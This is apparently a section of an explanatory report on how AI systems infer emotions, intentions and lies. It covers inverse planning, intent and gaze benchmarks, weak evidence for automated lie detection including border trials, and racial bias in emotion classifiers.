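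Dorn and colleagues tested a word list, trained classifiers and language models on 875 tweets from Los Angeles. About half the tweets had many features of African American Vernacular English, and for those, the labels treated as correct came only from African American annotators who spoke the dialect. SpanEmo, a popular trained classifier, wrongly detected anger in 25% of the non-angry tweets in General American English and 60% of those in the dialect. The GPT models' rate of false anger also more than doubled in the dialect. Swearing and related slang influenced the models and annotators from outside the community more than they influenced the dialect speakers. The gap is large, but the exact rates are uncertain because only three annotators spoke the dialect and the tweets date from 2010 to 2014.

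Language models can handle understatement more easily when the message includes facts that contradict it. In one of Anthropic's test prompts, a user reported having sharp chest pains for weeks but was sure they were nothing to worry about. Claude replied that it needed to be direct and that pains lasting weeks required proper attention. The symptoms were worrying whatever the user felt, so Claude did not have to detect hidden fear. It would have had no such facts if the user had written only "I'm fine".

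To study hidden emotions, Sofroniew and colleagues trained a separate probe on invented dialogues, including some in which a character concealed an emotion. On new dialogues of that kind, the probe identified the right emotion out of 15 in 76% of cases, compared with about 7% for random guessing. But when the researchers ran it on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most strongly contained little discernible emotion. They concluded that the probe had probably learned quirks of the invented dialogues instead of a general sign of hidden feeling.

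## How do systems infer what a person intends?

A voice agent can detect annoyance in "fine, whatever" without knowing what the customer intends to do. Inferring intent is a separate task, which the EU's ban on inferring emotions at work and in education does not mention. Intent is easier for developers to check, because they can often see later whether the customer cancelled, whereas no later event settles how annoyed the customer was.

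### Requests, goals and next actions

Asking for something is the most direct way to show that you want it, but a request can be vague. A customer who writes "Can you sort out my parcel?" to a shop might want a refund, a replacement or just a delivery date. The shop's system has to work out which from the context, or ask.

People may also leave a goal unstated. Someone who asks three questions about a returns policy is probably thinking of sending something back. Only that person can confirm the goal, so test sets often record observers' judgements of it instead, as most emotion test sets do.

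Predicting someone's next action requires less knowledge of their mind than inferring their wider goal. A driverless car has to predict whether a pedestrian at the kerb will step into the road, but not which shop they are walking to. Leyla Isik, a cognitive scientist at Johns Hopkins University, says in Neuroscience News' *AI Still Falls Short in Understanding Human Social Interactions* that a machine should be able to distinguish two people having a conversation from two people about to cross the street.

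A voice agent has to judge whether a speaker who pauses intends to continue. Waiting for a long silence makes the agent seem slow, but replying at the first pause can interrupt someone who is only thinking. *AI video chatbots are remarkably lifelike* (Fox, 2026) reports a test by the company Nuance Labs on 1,785 questions from recorded conversations. The timing of its chatbot's replies overlapped with that of human replies by 89%, compared with 35% for the next best system. Questions are probably easier than most speech because they invite a reply. A customer listing complaints gives fewer signs of having finished.

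*Decoding Pedestrian Crossing Intention from Egocentric Vision via Vision Language Models* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) studied pedestrians in virtual reality who shared a space with automated shuttles. Models were given two seconds of video from the pedestrian's point of view, like footage from smart glasses, and predicted whether the pedestrian would cross or yield in the next second. Models with no training on the task were right 57% to 63% of the time, compared with 57% for always giving the more common answer. Training raised the best score to 79%. Adding the pedestrian's gaze, position and speed raised one small model's score to about 83%.

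This study defined "intention" narrowly, counting a clip as "cross" if the pedestrian's speed stayed above a threshold for most of the next second. Someone who wanted to cross but stopped for a shuttle therefore counted as yielding, and current speed was a useful clue whatever the person's goal. The definition is sensible for avoiding collisions, but a good score does not show that a model can infer where a pedestrian is going. For use in cars, *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion* (2026) combines cues to a pedestrian's attention, position, situation and interactions.

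### Inverse planning

To infer a goal from someone's actions, an observer can assume that people act to reach their goals, then ask which goal best explains what they did. Researchers call this inverse planning, because a planner works from a goal to actions and the observer works backwards. Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, trace the approach to work by Chris Baker and colleagues in 2009. Its central formula is:

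P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is how likely the goal was before the person did anything. P(actions | goal) is how likely someone with that goal is to act this way. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer multiplies the two numbers for each possible goal, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose a visitor enters a lobby with two doors, A and B, and is equally likely to want either. A visitor going to A steps towards A with probability 0.8. A table partly blocks the way to B, so a visitor going to B steps towards A with probability 0.4. If the visitor steps towards A, multiplying each of these probabilities by the starting probability of 0.5 gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 for A and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 for B, so the probability of A rises from 0.50 to 0.67. If the visitor takes a second step the same way, the products are 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.32 and 0.4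 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.08, and the probability of A rises to 0.80.

The starting probabilities matter too. If nine visitors in ten want door B, the same two steps raise the probability of A only from 0.10 to 0.31, and B is still the better guess.

The 0.8 has to come from somewhere. One common method, which *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) uses, estimates how costly it would be to reach the goal after each possible action. Cheaper actions get higher probabilities, and a number called β sets how strongly the person is assumed to prefer them. If a step towards A leaves four metres to walk to that door, and a step away leaves six, then:

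P(step towards A | goal A) = e^(−4β) ÷ (e^(−4β) + e^(−6β))

With β at 0.69, this gives 0.8. With β at 0, it gives 0.5, which describes someone who wanders at random. With β at 2, it gives 0.98, which describes someone who almost never takes a wrong step.

### When people err, hesitate or pretend

The method assumes that people choose actions that serve their goals reasonably efficiently. Mistakes violate this assumption. Suppose the visitor wants door A but first steps away from it to avoid a wet patch on the floor. With the original figures, that step lowers the probability of A from 50% to 25%. Setting β at 2 would lower it to 3% or less, because someone that efficient would hardly ever step the wrong way. Assuming that people are very competent therefore makes the system very confident, even when it is wrong.

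A visitor who hesitates and stands still makes no progress towards either door, which gives the system little evidence about which one they want. If its list of goals does not include "undecided" or "waiting for a friend", it will still divide all the probability between the two doors.

Someone who knows how observers reason can also choose actions to influence what those observers infer. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) uses this idea to animate characters, choosing movements that will lead viewers to the right conclusion. In one of its experiments, viewers were nine times more likely to correctly identify the relationship between two characters than when the movements were chosen without considering the audience. People can use the same principle to mislead others about their intent, as when a footballer feints or a shoplifter pretends to browse.

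### From doors to real situations

Ying and colleagues tested inverse planning on animations in which two shapes push objects around, help each other or get in each other's way. Their program, SIMPLE, guesses each shape's goal, its strength and its attitude to the other shape. It then simulates how the shapes would move if the guess were right, compares the simulation with the video, and revises the guess using a stretch of the video that the simulation doesn't match.

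People identified the shapes' goals with 78% accuracy. SIMPLE was the most accurate of the programs tested, and it did not differ significantly from people in three of the four types of scene. When both shapes wanted the same object, SIMPLE was 59% accurate, compared with 76% for people. In those scenes, a neural network trained on the animations often misclassified a tug-of-war as cooperation, because both shapes were moving along with the object. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also less accurate than people. However, SIMPLE benefited from a built-in simulator of the shapes' simple world, and nobody has an equally good simulator for customers.

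In *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025), a language model estimates the probability of an action given a person's goal and beliefs. For example, it could estimate how likely a customer who wants a refund is to say "fine, whatever". Including beliefs helps explain actions that would otherwise look irrational, such as a visitor walking up to a locked door because they don't know it is locked.

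How much an action reveals about intent also depends on what else the person could have done. If "track parcel" is the only button on the page, clicking it reveals little about what the customer wants. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) points out that tests of inverse planning usually skip working out the alternatives. In its method, a language model generates them from the situation, the observed action and the question the observer is trying to answer.

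### Answering questions about video

A multimodal model can take a video and a question about a person's intent and produce an answer without listing possible goals or calculating their probabilities. The risk is that the model finds a shortcut to the right answer without reasoning about anyone's mind. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) raises this concern about deep learning in general.

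*IntentQA* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests whether systems can use context to infer the purpose of an action. It contains 16,297 multiple-choice questions about 4,303 videos of everyday life, such as why a man pointed at a screen. The videos include actions that serve different purposes in different settings. Pointing at a cup means "give me water" at the dinner table, but "wash this" beside a sink full of dirty cups. The dataset includes an item only if three annotators agreed that it met the selection criteria.

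They then made five harder versions, called contrast sets, by replacing one wrong answer to each question with a slightly altered copy of the right one. One set swaps the gender of a word, two change a noun and two change a verb, using either a close or a distant substitute. For example, if the right answer to why a woman walked back to a pushchair is "to push stroller", a contrast set might add "to drive stroller". The table gives the accuracy on the original questions and on the set with the closest verbs, which was the hardest for most systems.

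| Who or what answered | Original questions | With a similar verb added |
|---|---|---|
| People | 78.5% | 76.2% |
| The researchers' video model, with GPT-4 and written captions | 64.8% | 59.7% |
| Qwen, a vision-language model | 55.9% | 50.3% |
| The researchers' video model alone | 54.5% | 46.9% |
| GPT-4 with no video | 54.6% | 54.0% |

The video model lost the most points, while people lost only two. The model had learned to pick the answer that best matched what was visible, and "drive stroller" matches a moving stroller about as well as "push stroller" does.

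GPT-4's score barely fell on the contrast sets even though it did not see the video, which Li, Wei and colleagues take as a sign that common-sense reasoning is closer to how people answer. But GPT-4 could reject "drive stroller" just because the phrase is odd English, whatever the woman was doing. Its score even rose from 54.6% to 57.1% on the set that swaps genders, so some of the new wrong answers must have been easier to rule out than those they replaced. The contrast sets therefore reveal when a model relies on shortcuts in the pictures, but they still let it use the wording to rule out answers. GPT-4 got more than half the questions right without the video, so it did not infer those people's intentions from their behaviour.

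Some reference answers are debatable. When asked why a guitarist walked over to a keytar player during a performance, the best system answered "make music". The reference answer was "to energise him", but both might be right.

The models in this test are old, but newer ones have a related weakness. In *SocialReasonBench* (2026), which includes Gemini 3 Pro, models were generally better at recognising intent and predicting behaviour than at saying what caused an event or what would have happened otherwise. People scored between about 85% and 93% on all seven kinds of question. Inverse planning depends on this kind of "what if" reasoning, because the observer must consider what the person would have done with a different goal. A model that names the right intent but fails the "what if" question may be recognising a familiar scene.

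### Gaze and pointing

People tend to look at things they are about to use, so a glance can reveal a goal before any movement does. If a diner looks at an empty water jug and then at the waiter, the waiter can guess what the diner wants. Pointing at the jug would be an explicit cue, while the glance may be an implicit one. The glance is also weaker evidence, because people sometimes look at things just because they are bright or in the way.

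When several people are at a table, an observer must first work out who is looking at whom. *GRASP* (Kim, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models with about 1,000 questions on gaze, gestures such as pointing and reaching, and the two together. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 50.5% correctly, GPT-5.4 43.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 37.0%. Gemini did much better on gestures (68%) than on gaze (42%). It may have had an advantage, since the researchers used Gemini to label the gestures and write the questions.

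According to Kim and colleagues, models often base their answers on the general scene instead of the relevant glance. More reasoning did not fix this, since a long chain of reasoning that starts from the wrong person only makes the wrong answer more plausible. The small model Qwen3.5-9B scored 43.0% when it answered directly and 31.7% when it reasoned at length first. In the pedestrian study, accuracy also fell, from 63% to between 57% and 59%, when researchers asked a model to think step by step.

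The researchers then trained the model with a reward for mentioning the right people in its reasoning. Its score rose to 52.6%, compared with 44.6% after similar training without that reward. But the training and test questions were of the same kind, and the model gained less than two points on each of three other social video tests, so it seems to have learned mainly to answer that kind of question. Even a perfect score would show only that a model can identify who looked at what, which is the first step in inferring the diner's goal.

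### Relationships

What an action means also depends on the relationship between the people involved. Taking someone's phone out of their hand is probably a joke between friends and an attack between enemies. In inverse planning, the relationship changes how likely each goal is before the system observes the action.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PIVOTS-Bench*, tested whether models can judge relationships from 191 videos. For each pair of people, a model rated how one saw the other on six five-point scales:

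- equal or unequal in power
- superficially or intensely involved
- positive or negative
- personal or task-oriented
- temporary or lasting
- cooperative or competitive

GPT-5 scored 57% on videos from an existing social test and 59% on videos from YouTube. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 48% and 55%, and the open model Qwen3-32B scored 35% and 41%. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. GPT-5's lead is doubtful because it drafted the reference ratings and the researchers changed only a quarter of them.

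Words such as "father" or "boss" might reveal the speakers' relationship. When the researchers gave Qwen only the dialogue and removed these words, its score fell by 2.5 points on the first group of videos and 4.2 on the second. These drops are modest, so the model was not relying on such words alone. But when it also had the pictures, removing the words lowered its score by nearly nine points on the YouTube videos and slightly raised it on the others. The YouTube conversations were more restrained, and the researchers suggest that, without the role words, the model struggled to connect the pictures with who the speakers were.

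### Three-second scenes

People can often tell almost at once whether two strangers are interacting. *Modeling Dynamic Social Vision Highlights Gaps Between Deep Learning and Humans* (Garcia, McMahon and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 AI models with human judgements of 250 three-second videos. People rated each video on features such as how much the two people in it were facing each other, communicating or acting together. The researchers then tried to predict these ratings from each model's internal activity, much as in the probing studies described earlier, rather than putting the questions to the models.

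Many vision models predicted ratings of the scene's size about as well as the agreement between raters allowed, but they were much worse at predicting the social ratings. The best predictions of the social ratings came from language models given captions written by people, although even these fell short of the limit set by rater agreement. The caption writers had already done some of the interpretation, since the word "talking" in a caption indicates that the people are communicating. For most ratings, shuffling the words of the captions made no significant difference, so the predictions depended more on which words appeared than on who was doing what to whom.

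The vision models may have lacked fairly simple information. *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding* (Qin and Isik, 2025) describes each pair of people with just 12 numbers, which give their positions in three dimensions and the directions they faced. These numbers predicted the ratings almost as well as a full description of 45 points on each body. Without depth, the predictions were far worse. Adding the 12 numbers to the vision models made 99% of them better at predicting whether people were facing each other. Qin and Isik caution that judging motives and intentions probably takes more than position and direction.

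These findings do not apply directly to today's multimodal models. Nearly all the vision models tested processed single images, and Marketplace's *AI can't read the room* (2025) notes that the study left out some of the latest systems. On the longer videos that Mathur and colleagues used, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 79% of the questions correctly without sound or dialogue. That is only three percentage points below its score with the dialogue, so it must have inferred a good deal from what people did.

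### Learning from frowns, corrections and abandoned tasks

A robot or assistant can also learn what someone wanted from how they react to its actions. If a user rewrites the greeting of an email that an assistant drafted, frowns at the result or gives up halfway, the assistant can treat this as evidence that it misjudged the goal. Researchers call such reactions implicit feedback when the person does not mean them as a message, whereas telling the assistant "No, make it friendlier" would be explicit feedback.

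Inverse planning applies here too. The user took the trouble to change "Dear Ms Lee" to "Hi Sue", so they presumably preferred the second version. But they may like informal emails in general, or they may just know Sue well. If the assistant assumes the first explanation, it will also use first names in formal emails, such as one to a judge. It can instead keep both possibilities open until another email helps tell them apart.

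Giving up on a task is harder to identify, because people also leave when they have got what they came for. Suppose, for illustration, that the shop's chatbot solves 70% of customers' problems, and that 80% of the customers it helps leave silently, as do 60% of those it fails. Among 100 customers, 56 would leave silently with their problem solved and 18 would leave silently without a solution. About 76% of silent exits would therefore be successes, barely more than the 70% success rate among all customers. A system that counted every silent exit as a failure would be wrong about three times in four.

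A frown may have nothing to do with what a robot did, and even when it does, its timing may not show which action caused it. If a kitchen robot puts down a cup, opens a drawer and starts the dishwasher, and its owner then frowns, the robot cannot determine which action caused the frown, or whether the owner was frowning at a text message.

The lack of a reaction can also mislead. People let small mistakes pass because correcting them takes effort, so a robot that treats silence as approval may repeat a mildly annoying habit for months. The system's own choices also affect the evidence. If the shop's chatbot always offers a replacement first, many customers will accept one to save time, and the records will appear to show that customers prefer replacements.

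A system can avoid much of this guesswork by asking. A customer can answer "Would you like a replacement by Friday or a refund?" in a few seconds. A robot that can't tell which cup its owner wants can reach for one slowly enough for the owner to stop it. Constant questions would be tiresome, so it makes sense to ask only when the most likely goals call for different actions and a mistake would be hard to undo.

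## Can AI detect lies or guilt from behaviour?

When a customer says a parcel never arrived, the shop would like to know whether that is true or the customer is trying to get a second one free. Police officers and border guards face the same problem with far more at stake.

Detecting a lie is harder than recognising an emotion, partly because a liar has a reason to imitate an honest person, while an annoyed customer may not care whether the annoyance shows. Honest people also try to look honest, especially when they fear that nobody will believe them.

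Lying may produce few behavioural signs. Paul Ekman argued that strong feelings, such as the fear of getting caught, show in "microexpressions" lasting a fraction of a second. Other psychologists expected liars to show signs of mental effort. But when researchers pooled studies of 158 possible cues, they found that most had no link with lying and the rest were generally only weakly linked. Such cues are far too unreliable and unspecific to be dependable signs of lying. Nervousness is a particularly poor guide because suspicion makes honest people nervous too. *Influence of Stimulus Layout and Social Presence on Deception-Related Eye Movements* notes that a traditional test based on bodily reactions to stressful questions can wrongly implicate innocent people who react strongly.

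Researchers also need to know which statements are lies before they can score a detector. In a laboratory they can tell people to lie, but those people have little to lose if they are caught. Outside the laboratory, the truth is often in dispute. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) explains that even checking the facts is not enough. Someone who believes that the Sun goes round the Earth, but writes the opposite to seem educated, is deceiving the reader with a true statement.

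### How well people do

People are only slightly better than chance at spotting lies. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 24,483 people who judged statements without training or equipment. On average they were right 54% of the time, recognising 61% of truths and 47% of lies. Given equal numbers of true and false statements, they would therefore believe 57% of them.

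Psychologists call this tendency to believe people truth bias. It makes sense in everyday life, where most statements are honest and constant suspicion would be exhausting. But someone who believed everything would usually be right and still never catch a liar, so studies need to report accuracy separately for truths and lies.

Experience does not seem to help people detect lies. In a meta-analysis of 108 studies, police officers, detectives and judges were no more accurate than students. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) gives two possible explanations for people's poor results. They may look for the wrong cues, or there may be too few valid cues to find. Better training or a better camera could fix the first problem but not the second.

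The US government nevertheless spent $900 million between 2007 and 2013 on a programme to spot potential terrorists at airports, according to The Skeptic's *Digital deception detection doesn't work* (2026). The programme trained officers to look for 94 signs, including microexpressions, although nobody had shown scientifically that the method worked.

### How well AI models do

The Skeptic's article concludes that AI is no better than people at spotting liars, and recent tests of general-purpose models mostly support this. Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, ran 12 experiments in which Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash judged video or audio recordings. It was most accurate, at 57.7%, on people talking about their friends, where it tended to believe the speakers. But it judged more than three-quarters of students who denied cheating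 in a game to be lying.

*Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025) reports an experiment in which the model recognised 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths. Such a high detection rate for lies can be misleading, because most people are normally honest. If one person in ten were lying, the model would be right only 26% of the time. Similarly, when Markowitz and Levine used a realistic share of lies in a set of interviews that people judge with over 70% accuracy, the model's accuracy fell to 15.9%. Telling it to act as an FBI agent instead of a student made no meaningful difference.

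Models newer than Gemini 1.5 Flash have not solved the problem. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) gave 700 written statements and transcripts to four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The material included hotel reviews, opinions about friends, courtroom testimony and two sets of interviews about cheating. Each model judged every statement using summaries of seven theories of deception, one at a time. Overall accuracy was 54.6%, almost exactly the human average. Adding extracts from the research behind each theory barely changed accuracy, which was then 54.5%.

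The theories had a much larger effect on how often the models judged statements truthful. Models using truth-default theory, which holds that people are honest by default, judged 88% of the statements truthful. Models using the verifiability approach, which holds that liars avoid details that someone could check, judged only 32% truthful. The table compares these results with those for people and for Gemini.

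| Who or what judged | Truths recognised | Lies recognised | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, across many studies | 61% | 47% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, in one experiment | 19.5% | 85.8% | 52.7% |
| Four models, all theories, summaries only | 62.1% | 43.8% | 53.0% |
| Four models, truth-default theory | 88.7% | 12.8% | 50.8% |
| Four models, verifiability approach | 39.4% | 78.3% | 58.9% |

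Because 59% of the 700 statements were true, a program that always answered "true" would have been right slightly more often than the models were, even with the most successful theory.

Success on one topic did not carry over to others. Models given summaries with instructions to look for details and complications were right about 71% of the hotel reviews but only 52% of the opinions about friends. The reviews may be easier because the truthful ones came from sites such as TripAdvisor, while researchers paid people to invent the others. A detector could therefore succeed by distinguishing ordinary guests from hired writers, without detecting lies.

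Velutharambath and colleagues suspected that quirks of this kind explained much of the earlier success in detecting lies from text. They asked people to write an argument for a given statement and report whether they believed it. Detectors that did well on older datasets performed close to chance on these arguments, in both German and English. Supposed signs of lying, such as using "I" less often, were almost unrelated to whether the writers believed what they wrote. The language models usually classified the arguments as honest, often because the facts were correct. Larger models had the same bias, and asking for step-by-step reasoning made them classify too many arguments as deceptive instead.

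### Do the best results hold up?

Some systems have scored far higher. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2025) tested several on 121 video clips of defendants and witnesses in real trials, where the speakers had strong reasons to lie. GPT-4o was right 80% of the time when it received transcripts and a few labelled examples. A neural network trained on the pictures, sound and words reached 83%.

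However, the labels came from the trial outcomes. The researchers who built the collection counted a defendant's statements as lies if the court found the defendant guilty, so a wrongly convicted person would count as a liar. A system trained on these labels may learn what convicted people look and sound like rather than how people lie.

The collection is also small, with 121 clips of only 56 speakers. The study does not describe keeping each speaker's clips together when dividing them between training and testing, so a system could do well partly by recognising people it had already seen. GPT-4o may also have been trained on news reports about some of the cases, since the clips include the widely covered trial of Jodi Arias.

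The same methods did much worse on a laboratory collection from Miami University, in which 80 people described someone they liked and someone they disliked, once truthfully and once falsely. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 56% and the neural network's to 60%. Markowitz and Levine's models, which received no labelled examples, were right only 56% to 64% of the time on the courtroom transcripts, depending on the theory.

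*SVC 2026* (Zhu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that tested whether detectors could cope with unfamiliar settings. Entrants trained their systems on the courtroom clips, two laboratory collections and an American game show. The first round of testing used clips from a British comedy show in which players try to fool each other. In the second round, the best of 18 teams scored 71%, but the next two scored only 58% and 57%. Those two also had F1 scores of 8% and 11%, which suggests that their systems gave the same answer for nearly every clip.

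The winning system turned measurements of facial movement into short descriptions, then had a language model use them to estimate mental effort and suppressed emotion. Its score shows that some information can carry over between settings, although one success among 18 entries needs to be replicated. *Multimodal Behavioral Sensors for Lie Detection* (Grabowski, Łuczaj and Saeed, 2025) reports a score of 74.4% for a video model on clips from the British show. But a good score on one comedy show, where lying is part of the entertainment, is weak evidence that a model could detect lies in a police interview.

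The highest recent figures come from *Lie detection and language models* (Philosophy bear, 2026), a blogger's analysis of the Miami transcripts. The blogger trained two probes on the internal activity of Ministral-3-8B, a small language model, rather than asking a model who was lying. The probes, one for claims to like someone and one for claims to dislike someone, together classified 75% of the statements correctly. When picking the lie from two statements of the same kind by the same speaker, they were right 87% of the time. Adding labelled examples of the speaker's other statements raised this to 94%, though the blogger calls that figure provisional because information may have leaked from the training data into the test.

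People who watched the original videos were right only 52% of the time, and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, a far larger model, picked the lie in 69% of the pairs when asked directly. The probes detected something that both missed, but it was not a sign of lying, because the pattern that marked lies about liking someone was unrelated or even slightly opposed to the pattern that marked lies about disliking someone.

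The blogger concludes that the probes were detecting the speaker's real feelings. Someone who falsely claims to like a person dislikes them, so detecting the dislike exposes the lie. This could reveal what employees secretly think of their manager, which the blogger considers very bad news. It would not help our shop, because whether a parcel arrived is not a feeling.

### Lie detection at the border

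Governments have tried automated lie detection despite the weak evidence for it. In 2011 the UK Border Agency used an immigration desk to test a system that looked for stress and deception in facial and thermal images. The EU later spent €4.5 million on iBorderCtrl, in which an animated border guard questioned travellers while software looked for signs of lying. *EU's lie-detecting virtual border guards face court scrutiny* (The Star, 2021) reports that the iBorderCtrl trial ended in 2019.

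According to Best Practice AI, the developers claimed that machine learning could detect deception from signs of stress, mental effort, attempts to control one's behaviour and "duping delight", the pleasure of fooling someone. They modelled the system on an earlier one that some of them had tested on only about 30 people, half of whom lied on instruction. The earlier system was about 76% accurate, but with so few people, chance alone could move that figure by about 15 percentage points either way. Lying on instruction is also different from hiding something at a real border.

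Even a reliable accuracy of 76% would be a poor basis for stopping people. Suppose one traveller in 100 lies, and the system is right about 76% of liars and 76% of honest travellers. Among 10,000 travellers, it would flag 76 of the 100 liars and 2,376 of the 9,900 honest people, so only about 3% of those flagged would be lying.

Patrick Breyer, a German member of the European Parliament, sued in 2019 to obtain the project's documents on ethics, legality and results. The EU's General Court granted partial access in 2021, according to Breyer's *iBorderCtrl*. The court allowed the public to see general discussion of how reliable and lawful such technology was, but held that commercial interests justified withholding information about the specific system. Breyer appealed and lost in 2023, according to Biometric Update's *EU court rules research can be trade secret*. The rulings left the public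 unable to examine the full evaluation of the taxpayer-funded trial.

US Defense Department slides have also described AI tools that would estimate trustworthiness from text, voices and faces. In autumn 2026, officials said their current polygraph work did not use large language models, facial coding or voice analysis, according to Sternstein (2026) in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* They did not say whether they had dropped other models that look for "deceptive speech".

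### When a lowered head counts as guilt

The case of Melissa Lucio in Texas shows what can happen when someone treats demeanour as evidence. Lucio's two-year-old daughter, Mariah, died of a head injury in 2007. Prosecutors pointed to bruises on Mariah's body and said Lucio had beaten her, while Lucio said Mariah had fallen down a flight of stairs. A jury convicted Lucio in 2008, and she was sentenced to death.

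A Texas Ranger testified that the lowered head and averted gaze of a mother accused of hurting her child were signs of guilt, according to InternetUA's *Від усмішки Мони Лізи до судових вироків* (2026). No AI was involved in this judgement. Levine (2018) notes that people everywhere believe liars avoid eye contact, so jurors may have found the testimony persuasive. But a mother might also look down from grief or exhaustion, whether or not she had hurt her child.

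The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals halted Lucio's execution in 2022, two days before it was scheduled. InternetUA reports that Barrett and colleagues' conclusion that a face cannot reveal feelings or guilt helped to stop it. The court also ordered a review of other evidence, including new scientific evidence about the injuries and claims that prosecutors had withheld material helpful to the defence. In 2024, the judge who had presided over the trial found Lucio "actually innocent".

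On 24 September 2026, the appeals court rejected that finding by five votes to four. Runnels (2026), in *Lower court's findings on Melissa Lucio's innocence struck down*, reports that the majority thought the judge had relied too heavily on Lucio's version of events. One dissenting judge objected that the majority had ignored the prosecutors' admission that they withheld important evidence. Lucio's lawyers said they would turn to the federal courts, according to ABC News' *Texas appeals court rejects ruling of innocence for woman on death row* (2026). She was still under a death sentence when Brown (2026) reported on the case in *Melissa Lucio stays on Texas death row* on 9 October.

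Software could make the same assumption as the officer. Lucio's denials would count as lies under the rules of the courtroom collection because she was convicted. A system trained on those denials could learn to associate a lowered head with deceit, and its score would improve whenever it agreed with the verdict.

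## Whose emotions are misread, and why?

An emotion detector can be fairly accurate overall and still treat one group of people much worse than another. *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (Rhue, 2018) compared how two commercial systems, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API, scored Black and white professional basketball players in 400 official portraits from the NBA's 2016–17 season. The portraits suited this comparison because the players were all men of similar age and build, wore similar clothes and looked at the camera.

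In The Conversation's *Emotion reading tech fails the racial bias test*, Rhue compares results for Darren Collison, who is Black, and Gordon Hayward, who is white. Face++ gave their smiles almost the same score, 48.7 and 48.1 out of 100, but rated Collison's expression 39.2% happy and 27% angry, and Hayward's 59.7% happy and 0.13% angry. Microsoft's system scored both men above 90% for happiness but detected a little contempt in Collison and none in Hayward.

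Across all the portraits, Face++ scored Black players as twice as angry as white players on average, and Microsoft's system scored them as three times as contemptuous. Rhue then compared players with similarly broad smiles to check whether the white players were smiling more. Face++ still scored the Black players as angrier, however much they smiled. Microsoft's system scored them as more contemptuous only when their expressions were ambiguous, and the difference disappeared as the smiles widened.

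Software also produced the smile scores. If it underrated Black players' smiles, the Black players were smiling more broadly than the white players they were matched with, and the true gap was larger than it appeared. If it overrated their smiles, the true gap was smaller. Nobody asked the players how they felt, but it is hard to see why Black players would have been angrier while posing for the same kind of portrait.

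### Smiles and neutral faces

Those systems are now old, but newer classifiers show a similar pattern. In *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, Khan and Stinson (2025) tested two classifiers, one trained on AffectNet and the other on RAF-DB, both popular collections of photographs. They ran the classifiers on FairFace, a third collection, in which observers had labelled each person's race. They then checked a sample of the faces that the classifiers had labelled angry, sad, disgusted or contemptuous. The table gives the share that were actually smiling or neutral.

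| Race, as judged by observers | Smiling | Neutral |
|---|---|---|
| White | 23.4% | 32.7% |
| Black | 33.0% | 51.2% |
| East Asian | 35.6% | 47.8% |
| Southeast Asian | 37.7% | 41.6% |
| Indian | 35.2% | 53.9% |
| Latino | 29.8% | 42.7% |

In total, 84% of the Black faces with a negative label were smiling or neutral, compared with 56% of the white faces. For neutral faces, every group in the table differed significantly from white people. For smiling faces, the difference was not significant for Latino people or Middle Eastern people (the latter are not in the table).

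These percentages are calculated only from faces that received negative labels, so they do not give the chance that a smiling Black person will get one. They also depend on how often each group really scowled. If the white people in FairFace scowled more often, a larger share of their negative labels would be correct even if the classifiers treated everyone alike. The results therefore suggest bias but do not measure its size.

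### Race in words and race in pictures

A model can also stereotype people without misreading an expression. *Seeing Race, Feeling Bias* (Kamruzzaman, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2025) tested four open multimodal models on 2,100 short descriptions of events, such as a former friend spreading rumours. The models had to name the main emotion a particular person would feel in response. The prompt identified the person in words (for example, "a Black male"), with a photograph of a neutral face, or with both. Because the events were the same for everyone and the faces were neutral, the models had little besides race and gender to base different answers on.

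When the prompt used words alone, the models attributed anger to Black people about 34,300 times, 39% more often than to Asian people (about 24,600 times). They attributed shame most often to Asian people. They attributed guilt to white people about 20,000 times, compared with 13,800 for Latin people. With photographs alone, the models still attributed anger most often to Black people, but the differences between races were smaller. When the prompt used both words and photographs, the differences were in between.

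The models could usually identify a person's race from a photograph. When Kamruzzaman and colleagues asked them to, they were right 77% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Race still affected their answers less when the prompt didn't name it.

Most of the differences were statistically significant, including 47 of 48 comparisons between races with words alone and 38 of 48 with photographs alone. But the models gave more than 28 million usable answers, many of them from repeating the same prompt, and with so many answers even a trivial difference can be significant. The size of the differences is more informative, and a gap of 39% is large enough to matter.

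Among Black people, the models attributed anger most often to those with the darkest skin. This part of the study used only about 16 photographs for each combination of gender and skin tone, so a few unusual faces could have affected the result. For both men and women, nine of the 24 comparisons between skin tones were not significant. Skin tone alone could not explain the models' answers, because they also differed between Asian, Latin and white people with the same skin tone.

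*Bias and Fairness on Multimodal Emotion Detection Algorithms* (Schmitz, Ahmed and Cao, 2022) found that text produced less bias than sound or video. This is compatible with the later study because the two used different kinds of text. A transcript of what someone said may contain few clues to their race, whereas a description such as "a Black male" states it. This suggests that a shop should keep such descriptions out of a customer's file, where they could also affect judgements of rudeness. *Evaluating the Impact of Racial Cues on MLLMs Judgements of Politeness* (Kamruzzaman and Kim, 2025) found that models were far more likely to call the same remark "very offensive" when the prompt attributed it to a Black person.

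### Copying human stereotypes

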